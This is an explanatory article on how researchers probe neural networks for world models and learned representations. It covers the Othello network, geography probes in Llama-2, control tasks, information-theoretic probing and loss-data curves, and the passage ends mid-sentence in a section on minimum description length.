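# How Researchers Test Whether Neural Networks Learn World Models and Transferable Representations

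## The claims under test and what would count as a world model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. Two networks that predict equally well may have learned different things. One may rely on correlations that happen to hold in its training data. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a network for classifying photographs of skin lesions that had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer, because the malignant examples more often contained one. The other network may compute something like a description of the process behind the data, which researchers call a world model. The difference matters most when conditions change and the correlations no longer hold. Researchers have devised several kinds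 of test to tell the two cases apart, but they disagree about what the tests establish, partly because they mean different things by "world model".

### A network that has only seen lists of moves

Much of the debate concerns a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a network on them, giving it each game only as a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5. There are 60 possible entries, or tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied at the start. The training data did not include the board, the discs'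 colours or the fact that C4 is next to B4.

The network was trained on next-token prediction. Given the moves so far, it assigns a score to each of the 60 tokens, and training raises the score of the move that came next. Large language models learn from text in the same way, with words or parts of words as tokens. Developers call this long first round of training pretraining, and any further training on a particular task fine-tuning.

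The Othello network processes the list of moves in eight successive stages, called layers. Each layer produces 512 numbers, called activations, for every move in the list. These activations are the input to the next layer, and the last layer produces the 60 scores. A representation is the mapping from inputs to activations at a chosen layer.

After training, the network's top-scored move was illegal 0.01% of the time on games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this low error rate. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a network after removing every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

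Someone who says that this network has learned Othello may be making any of five claims.

The activations may encode the board, meaning that some method can recover the contents of each square from them. This is a weak claim because the move list determines the board, so activations that held only a compressed copy of the list would satisfy it. The first evidence from Othello came from a fairly powerful probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's frozen activations. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, was unimpressed by this evidence because the probe might have computed the board itself.

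The board may also be easy to extract. Usually this means a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, can recover it. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reached about 99.5% accuracy with linear probes once they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

Another claim is that the network uses the encoded board. When Nanda and colleagues altered the activations to encode a different board, the predicted moves changed to match it.

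The representation may help on new tasks, for instance by letting the network learn Othello on a 10×10 board faster than an untrained network would. But a network can encode the board and use it on one task without the representation helping on others.

Finally, the encoded board may be part of a coherent model of the game, with compact rules that apply everywhere. Mitchell describes a 2024 project in which student researchers examined single neurons of the Othello network and found narrow local rules. One neuron, roughly, marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. Individual rules are sometimes wrong and some contradict each other, but added together they nearly always give the right board. The students conjectured that the network has no crisp algorithm for the board. If they are right, the network encodes the board in an easily readable form and uses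 it, but lacks a coherent model.

Similar distinctions apply to language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern in the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. A detector of bridges in general, or of famous landmarks, would also respond to it, so Anthropic's researchers checked that the strongest responses occur only for this bridge. This check didn't show whether the model uses the pattern, so they then forced its value to ten times the normal maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge.

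### A definition in terms of internal states

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, express several of these claims as equations. The world W is whatever produces the data, and an observation function α maps W to the input data X. The network is a function f from X to outputs Y. Splitting f at some layer gives f₁, which computes the activations Z from X, and f₂, which computes Y from Z.

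Now let M be a simplified description of the world, and let φ be the function that gives the correct description for each state of the world. The activations contain the world model M if there is a function g from Z to M such that

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every w in W.

Describing the world directly gives the same result as passing an observation of it through the network up to the chosen layer and then applying g.

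Both φ and g must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. Otherwise the definition excludes nothing, because anyone could pick an arbitrary g, call its outputs M, and define φ as the whole chain from the world to those outputs. A very complicated g would also tell us little about the network, because g might be computing M itself. Researchers usually choose linear functions or the value of a single neuron for g. Simplicity is harder to define for φ, because the real world has no known mathematical form. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg settle for functions that a person can understand, in practice often labels from human raters, and they concede that this class is vague.

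Their main example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best systems of the time. The table lists this case beside the Othello network.

| Symbol | Sentiment neuron | Othello network |
|---|---|---|
| W | Reviewers, their feelings and the writing of reviews | A game in progress, with its board |
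| α | Writing and collecting the reviews | Writing down the moves |
| X | Review text so far | Move list so far |
| Z | Activations of the neurons | Activations after a chosen layer |
| Y | Next character | Scores for the 60 squares |
| M | The writer's sentiment | Contents of the 64 squares |
| φ | A person's label for the sentiment | Reading the board |
| g | The value of one neuron | A linear probe |

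Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take an approximate match as evidence for a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour, with rules of thumb perhaps explaining the rest. Their definition covers encoding and easy extraction, and a further condition covers use. The definition does not require the representation to help on new tasks, and it allows considerable incoherence.

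### When a world model is trivial

Even with simple functions, a network can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model *learned* only if no comparably simple function reads M directly off the input X. In Othello, for example, we can write the input as 60 numbers, with a 1 for every square that appears in the move list and a 0 for the others. Discs never leave the board, so these numbers already show which squares are occupied, and a probe that finds occupied squares in the activations only recovers information that was in the input. The numbers don't show a disc's colour, which depends on every later capture.

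Researchers disagree about whether language models' representations of geography count as world models. Gurnee and Tegmark showed in 2024 that linear probes recover the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama-2, a language model from Meta, and they took this as evidence of "literal world models". In *muddles about models*, Marcus had little doubt about the result but rejected the inference, arguing that a correlation with location is not a causal model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raised the more specific objection that counts of which words appear near each other in text already contain a rough linear geography, since neighbouring places share vocabulary about language, culture and weather.

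Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, took 39,585 places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data and replaced the model activations with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of 300 numbers that summarise which words tend to appear near a given word in a corpus. Linear probes on these vectors predicted coordinates with an R² (the share of variation a prediction accounts for) of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama-2. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79.

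The language model is still more accurate. For places with a Wikipedia vector, half of the predictions from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 fell within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the Wikipedia vectors. But guessing each place's position from its country alone gives an R² of about 0.96, so high scores mostly reflect sorting places into countries. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average position. Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy cannot settle whether language models have world models.

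Why should word counts contain a map? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical answer. Suppose that the probability of finding words i and j near each other depends on their individual frequencies and on the distance d between the things they name:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(d).

Word-embedding methods compress the table of co-occurrences into its strongest patterns. For items spaced evenly around a loop, such as the months, these patterns are sine and cosine waves. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest, and the months form a circle. On a map, the slow waves run across the territory, and a weighted sum of enough of them approximates a straight slope from south to north, which is all a linear probe for latitude needs. Karkada and colleagues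 prove that the probe's relative squared error shrinks roughly as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of waves kept and D is the number of dimensions of the space. The proof assumes evenly spaced items. For the 48 contiguous US states, they computed the patterns numerically and found that these agreed well with both word embeddings and language models.

The circle of months remained even after Karkada and colleagues erased all co-occurrences between months, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those of major and minor chords, where the circle of fifths emerges.

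Read literally, the "learned" condition compares the activations with the network's own input. A prompt that is just a town's name contains no word counts, so the network must have learned them from its training corpus. Llama-2 may well have learned its geography, but word association would have been enough to produce most of the probe results.

Takens's theorem, a result about dynamical systems, concerns inputs that contain the model more directly. It applies to a system whose state consists of n numbers and changes by a fixed smooth rule. If a single number is recorded at each moment, then under mild assumptions, windows of 2n + 1 successive recordings form a smoothly deformed copy of the system's states. A pendulum has n = 2, for angle and velocity, so five readings of the angle suffice. If a probe recovers the velocity from the activations of a network trained to predict the next angle,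 the network need not have discovered any hidden physics, because the difference between the last two readings already approximates the velocity and is a linear function of the input. In harder cases, the copy in the raw data may be bent, and a network that straightens it, so that a linear probe succeeds on the activations but fails on the input, would still meet the condition.

A linear function on a larger space has more parameters and can fit more by chance, which complicates such comparisons. To check for this, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest passing the input through a random function with as many outputs as there are real activations, and testing whether a probe does equally well on those outputs.

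They call a world model *emergent* if no simple function computes it from the output Y. This excludes trivial cases on the output side. For example, a network trained to print the Othello board after every move would have to contain the board, so finding it inside would not be surprising. *Emergent* here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

A model can be learned and emergent but have no effect on the output, if later layers take their information from other activations. A *causal* world model must affect the output. In the complete form, M alone determines the output, which is realistic only for small synthetic tasks such as modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face). The partial form requires only that M determine some varying aspect of the output. For example, the network wrote negative text when Radford's group fixed the sentiment neuron at zero and positive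 text when they fixed it at one. The neuron therefore controls the tone of the review, though it generally cannot determine the next character.

A *local* world model satisfies the equations only for part of the world. For example, one language model tracked the state of a small domain from English descriptions of actions, but nobody had shown that the same representation explained its behaviour on other text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that general-purpose systems will only ever have local models.

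### Other senses of "world model"

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately exclude behaviour from their definition, because a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Behavioural definitions, such as that of Vafa and colleagues, instead compare what a network does with what the true world allows. The tic-tac-toe example is a weaker objection to these definitions than it seems, because the game is so small. No table could hold all of Othello, so good behaviour there is better evidence that the network uses something more compact than a table. Behavioural tests also don't require the researcher to choose a layer and a probe. However, they reveal little about how the network produces its answers, which is what most of the debate is about.

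The definition also requires only a representation of the current state of the world. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by acting, a world model must predict the effects of actions. *From Tokens to States* (2026) gives the usual formal version: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, and a starting distribution ρ₀. A planner applies T repeatedly to simulate actions before taking any. By this standard, researchers would need evidence that the network can compute the Othello board after a move nobody has made yet, not just an accurate readout of the current board.

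The formal version can also be met trivially. *From Tokens to States* points out that every language model fits it if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The fit is exact, but it is not evidence about whether the model represents the things the text describes.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets a much more demanding definition. Under it, a world model is a compressed model of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with limited computing resources, that lets an agent infer the current state and what its actions would change. Other researchers apply the same label to video generators that don't represent actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition and proposes separating predictive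 world models, which forecast the results of actions and support decisions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic images or sound but may not allow control.

Mitchell's essay lists several looser definitions, most of which require a world model to be causal, abstract and useful for the tasks at hand. It also presents a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. For the solar system, a look-up table holds only stored answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator. Mitchell classes the geographic information in word co-occurrences as a map, and knew of little evidence for simulators inside language models. Li,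 Viégas and Wattenberg say their definition describes maps.

A model's place on Andreas's scale also depends on how much work a user must do to get an answer from it. Mitchell notes that when the model is inside a network, it is far from clear what the user is. The obvious candidate is the rest of the network, but later layers may not be able to use information that a researcher's probe can easily read.

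## Reading properties out of a network with probes

Researchers usually test whether activations encode a property, such as the contents of an Othello board, by training a probe to predict it from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for networks that classify images, and two groups working on language developed it independently in the same year.

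### The procedure

Suppose the property is the part of speech of each word in a sentence. The researcher freezes the network's weights and runs labelled sentences through the network. For each word, the researcher saves the activations at a chosen layer together with the correct label. The researcher then fits the probe to some of these pairs, the training set, and measures its accuracy on the rest, the test set.

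A linear probe computes Wh + b to turn the activations h into one score per label, and predicts the label with the highest score. For a numerical property such as latitude, Wh + b is itself the prediction. Training adjusts only the weights W and the constants b. A nonlinear probe is a small network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), that passes the activations through one or two hidden layers before computing the scores.

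Data must be split carefully into training and test sets when examples resemble each other. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed activations that language models produced while writing out their reasoning. Activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so a probe could do well on a random split by recognising which chain an activation came from. The researchers therefore split the data by question and tested each probe only on chains absent from its training data.

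Alain and Bengio placed a probe after each block of layers in ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs. The probes' error fell almost steadily, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their skill and their materials.

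If the probe is powerful enough, high accuracy may show only that the probe itself has learned the task. The property may also be easy to predict from the raw input, or the probe may be detecting a different property that is correlated with the labelled one. Researchers use different controls for these problems.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using English text with each word labelled with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. ELMo's activations usually reveal which word it has just read. A probe can therefore score well by memorising a tag for each word, such as verb for "walk", without using anything ELMo computed about the sentence.

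Researchers use a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe they use on the real task to predict these tags. ELMo, the network being probed, cannot have learned the random tags, so any success must come from the probe memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

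On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP was slightly more accurate, but it learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

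The two probes also made different mistakes. The MLP often tagged "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP had combined separate cues for plurals and for names into a distinction that ELMo might not make.

The next table compares ELMo's two layers and an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. The control accuracies follow from the other two columns.

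| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | MLP | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Probes on the first layer predict parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but probes on the second layer are more selective. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a word's identity, which is a strong clue to its part of speech, is easier to read from the first layer. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may have little to do with grammar.

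Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one for part-of-speech tagging by the same two steps. But low selectivity does not always mean the probe is at fault. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier. The method got 74.48% of random tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help a probe learn random labels. A representation that separates words well makes any labelling of them easier to learn, even a random one.

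Control tasks of this kind also need inputs that recur. If each place name appears only once in a dataset, no probe can predict random coordinates for names it has not seen. Even a large probe will score at chance on the control task, so subtracting that score from its score on the real task adds no information.

### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. A linear probe on the image had an error of about 8%. A probe on the output of the first few layers, whose weights were still random, had an error of about 2%. The random layers had combined the pixels in many ways, and some of the combinations happened to be useful for the probe.

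Probing results need at least two comparisons besides chance. A probe on the raw input shows how much is readable before the network processes it, and a probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much the architecture contributes without training. The raw-input comparison tests Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's "learned" condition.

These comparisons can be hard to interpret. With ELMo, the linear probe scored 96.6% on the second layer and 96.3% on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang use the results on random tags to argue that the probe on the second layer must have used something ELMo had learned, while the probe on the untrained network could rely more on word identity. They also cite a more direct test by Zhang and Bowman from 2018, in which the trained network clearly beat the untrained one when the probe had less training data.

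For language, static word vectors are a natural substitute for the raw input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared such vectors with the activations of multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages. In the paper's English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on static vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT to 0.23. BERT improved on the static vectors in only five of eleven languages. Its advantage was more consistent for the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on the sentence, but never exceeded about 12% of the total uncertainty.

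### The dispute over probe size

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour small probes, but Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train.

Their argument treats probing as a measurement of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Researchers can't compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss is always at least that large. Subtracting this loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, it makes no sense to worry that the probe has "learned the task" instead of finding the answer in the representation, because a probe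 can only learn to predict the label from information in R.

They also objected to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is a large part of knowing a language.

In the same framework, a network computes its activations R from the sentence S, and processing can only lose information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but none about the network.

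This proof does not depend on training. If an untrained Othello network gives different activations for different move lists, its activations contain full information about the board. Measuring the amount of information therefore cannot distinguish a network that has learned the game from one that hasn't.

Defenders of small probes reply that what matters is how easily the information can be extracted. Alain and Bengio had already illustrated this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of the bytes in an image file. The printout contains more information, but only the picture helps someone who has to run away. Similarly, information about the photograph cannot increase from layer to layer in ResNet-50, yet the linear probes become more accurate because the layers rearrange the information into a form that a weighted sum can use.

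Pimentel and colleagues accepted much of this. They suggested that future work should focus on ease of extraction, but warned that it is hard to define. Counting a probe's layers, for instance, is a poor measure, because a single hidden layer that is wide enough can approximate almost any function. Voita and Titov had proposed one alternative, description length, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

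In research on world models, it seems better to measure how easily a probe can extract information than how much information there is, since the total amount is often known before anyone trains a probe. A linear probe is not always the right choice, however. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for the word on which each word depends grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and a two-hidden-layer MLP reached 93.9%. Some of the difference may reflect structure that the simplest probe could not extract. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with the least powerful probe and justifying any additional complexity.

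### What a failed linear probe shows

A linear probe can fail even when the activations fully determine the property. Suppose one activation in an Othello network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move (+1) or the opponent (−1), and another records whether Black (+1) or White (−1) is about to move. The disc is black exactly when the product is +1. No weighted sum of the two activations gives the right colour in all four cases, but a small nonlinear probe can learn the rule easily. This is why Nanda and colleagues' linear probes worked best with the labels "mine" and "yours".

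A probe can also fail because it has too little training data. Pimentel and colleagues proved that BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's tag as the static vector does. Yet in six of their eleven languages, the probe on BERT did slightly worse. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a limited training set. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong layer, or the wrong word in the sentence. Barez and colleagues therefore list "the property is not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy cannot support.

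Alain and Bengio point out that training a linear probe can't get stuck in a local minimum, so with enough data, its failure is good evidence that no weighted sum of the activations at that point in the network predicts the property well. In ResNet-50, probes for a photograph's category fail at the first block but succeed later. Since the first block has access to the whole photograph, this difference shows that the intervening layers made the category easier to read.

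### Place and time in Llama-2

The best-known probing study of geography is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). Gurnee and Tegmark collected place names with their coordinates, and names of people, titles of works and news headlines with their dates. They ran each name, title or headline through the Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and the smaller Pythia models, and saved the activations at its last token.

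Their probe was a ridge regression. If each row of A holds the activations for one name and Y holds the true coordinates or dates, the probe's weights W minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which limits overfitting when each name has 4,096 to 8,192 activations.

The table gives the R² on held-out names, from probes about 60% of the way through the network. The last two columns give the largest model's proximity error, which is the share of names whose predicted positions fall closer to a place's true position than the place's own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, Gurnee and Tegmark removed a whole block, such as a country or a decade, from the probe's training data and tested on that block.

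| Names | Number | R², 7B | R², 70B | Error, block included | Error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
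| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units scored only slightly higher than the linear one, reaching 0.926 for world places in the largest model. Asking the model for the location before giving the name also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably.

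Gurnee and Tegmark held out blocks because their linear probe might have learned the map from the labels instead of finding it in the model's activations. A model might represent only which country a place is in, with a separate direction in its activations for each country. The probe could then predict latitude by assigning each direction the latitude of its country.

Holding out a country more than doubled the error for world places, though the error stayed well below chance. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model represents geography and that the probe memorises how to convert it into coordinates. They conceded that groupings that don't follow national borders could produce the same pattern.

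The probes may be reading clues in the input names rather than geography the models learned. A simple classifier could often tell a French town from a Japanese one by spelling, and Barenholtz found that knowing the country is enough for a high score. The proper baselines are therefore a probe on the tokens of the name and a probe on an untrained copy of the model. The rise in accuracy across layers does not replace these baselines, because before the first layer the activations at the last token of "St. Peter's Basilica" reflect only that token, and later layers would add information from the earlier tokens even in an untrained network.

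The comparison between models is stronger evidence. Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion. Untrained networks have no such difference. So Llama-2 probably learned much of what the probes found, even if only as word associations.

New York is a harder test, because the language of a place's name reveals little about where in the city it is. The largest model reached an R² of only 0.359 there, and its error for held-out boroughs was close to chance. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a low score because many of the places are obscure.

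### Probes that follow a correlated property

If the probes in Llama-2 used the country to predict latitude, they were reading a correlated property instead of latitude itself. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls such a property a nuisance and shows why accuracy cannot show whether a probe depends on it. Suppose the target T and the nuisance N are each 0 or 1, and a probe's score is T + 0.5N. The score is at least 1 when T = 1 and at most 0.5 when T = 0, so the probe separates the two cases perfectly. But changing N alone still moves the score half as much as changing T does.

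Klein trained many linear probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one setting, the probes had to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, regardless of whether it praised the food. The two opinions agreed in 90% of the training reviews. Klein then tested the probes on reviews in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. Among Qwen probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, this edit moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between scores for good and bad service, depending on the probe.

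In another setting, the probes distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses'. On Qwen, swapping the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap, depending on the probe, although the probes were again equally accurate. The problem was much smaller when the probes classified the sentiment of product reviews and the nuisance was the presence of words such as "not". Across settings, the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so more accurate probes were not consistently less sensitive.

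Most of the systematic effect disappeared when Klein trained the probes on data in which target and nuisance were uncorrelated. When such data are unavailable, researchers can test probes on cases where the two conflict, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. Choosing probes by their performance on these cases reduced the sensitivity wherever it had been substantial, with little loss of accuracy. The method works only for nuisances that the researcher has thought of and labelled.

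Sometimes the nuisance is a difference between two collections of text. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model saw a text during training. One probe, by Liu and colleagues, scored 69.8 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect) on a benchmark of Wikipedia texts. But the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones, and a classifier with no access to the model can also tell the two groups apart. On models for which the seen and unseen texts came from the same dataset, the probe scored 54.0 and 51.9.

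Braun requires the two collections to be so well matched that nobody could tell which collection a text came from by reading it. Random assignment achieves this exactly, but only someone who controls the model's training can use it. Braun's probes initially produced one significant result (p = 0.0075), but it was no longer significant (p = 0.0745) once Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the baseline.

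### Directions that depend on the prompt

Some linear probes require no fitting. The researcher averages the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracts one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and the probe's score for a new input is its position along that direction. Several groups have used this method to measure whether language models recognise that someone is testing them, and have compared results across models of different sizes.

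Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that these comparisons depend heavily on wording. Noël wrote six prompts that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs with identical task text. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe accuracy was +0.94 for one pair and −0.82 for another, although both pairs described the test in the same way. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 were negative. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and both results fell within the range of these correlations.

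The trend for a given pair was largely the same when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the test items, which suggests that the correlations are not just noise, even though they come from only four models. The directions also differed between pairs. Two directions built from the same pair of wordings, using different tasks, were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37, or an angle of about 68°. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could have a similar problem. The probes' scores barely changed when Gurnee and Tegmark asked for the location, but equally accurate probes can point in different directions.

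Noël also built a direction that contained no information about testing, but it reproduced a substantial part of each published score. The test prompts in the standard dataset were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the non-test prompts were real user requests, so the two sets differed in style as well as purpose.

Noël claims that a direction from a single pair of prompts is a poor measure of whether models represent being tested, not that they fail to represent it. On an index of how reliably the scores rank the four models, where 1 is perfect, a design with one pair of wordings scores 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise that only to 0.021, while unlimited pairs of wordings would raise it to 0.541.

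## Measuring how much data a representation saves

Pimentel and colleagues left open how to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. One option is to count the labelled examples the probe needs. For instance, a probe might need a few thousand labelled positions to read the board from a trained Othello network, but millions from an untrained one.

### Loss-data curves

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares representations using a loss-data curve, which plots a probe's average loss L(n) on held-out examples against the number n of labelled examples used to train it. The researcher freezes the representation and, for each n in a chosen range, trains a new probe from scratch on n examples, measures its held-out loss, and averages the result over several random samples. The loss is usually cross-entropy,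 the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label.

Older measures use only one point on this curve. Held-out loss or accuracy describes the probe at the dataset size the researcher used. Mutual information depends on the loss that an ideal probe would reach with unlimited data, at the far right end of the curve.

Comparing representations at only one dataset size can mislead, because their ranking can change as labels are added. Whitney and colleagues trained probes to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset from three representations: the raw pixels, a hidden layer of a network trained to classify photographs, and an eight-number code from a variational autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input). With 60 labels, the autoencoder had the lowest loss at 0.70, followed by the photograph network at 0.88 and the pixels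 at 1.54. With 31,936 labels, the autoencoder had the highest loss at 0.13, compared with 0.10 for the pixels and 0.05 for the photograph network.

Whitney and colleagues also construct an example that makes the reason for the crossing easy to see. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label records whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong, for example, 10% of the time. A probe using this copy reaches 90% accuracy almost immediately but can never exceed it. The other representation is the string itself, which is useless until the learner has about d examples. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, then recovers the positions exactly, and every later prediction is correct.

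### Sending the labels in as few bits as possible

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov reduce the whole curve to a single number. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The number is how many bits she would need, which the researcher calculates without sending anything.

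If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, an ideal code for that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. Bob has no trained probe at the start, so the two of them build one along the way:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each one takes log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on these t₁ examples, starting from the same random weights, so their probes are identical. Alice uses hers to encode the next labels, up to number t₂.
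3. Both train a new probe on all t₂ examples, and they continue in this way until Alice has sent all n labels.

If pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples and hⱼ is the activations for example j, the total length of this online code is

t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ),

where j runs over the labels in the block from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Because a probe never encodes labels from its own training data, the average cost of a label in this block is the held-out loss L(tᵢ). The whole block therefore takes about (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) · L(tᵢ) bits, which is the area of a rectangle whose width is the block and whose height is the loss at its left edge. Added together, the rectangles approximate the area under the loss-data curve from 0 to n. A representation gets a short code if its curve falls early and ends low.

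Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's random tags, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

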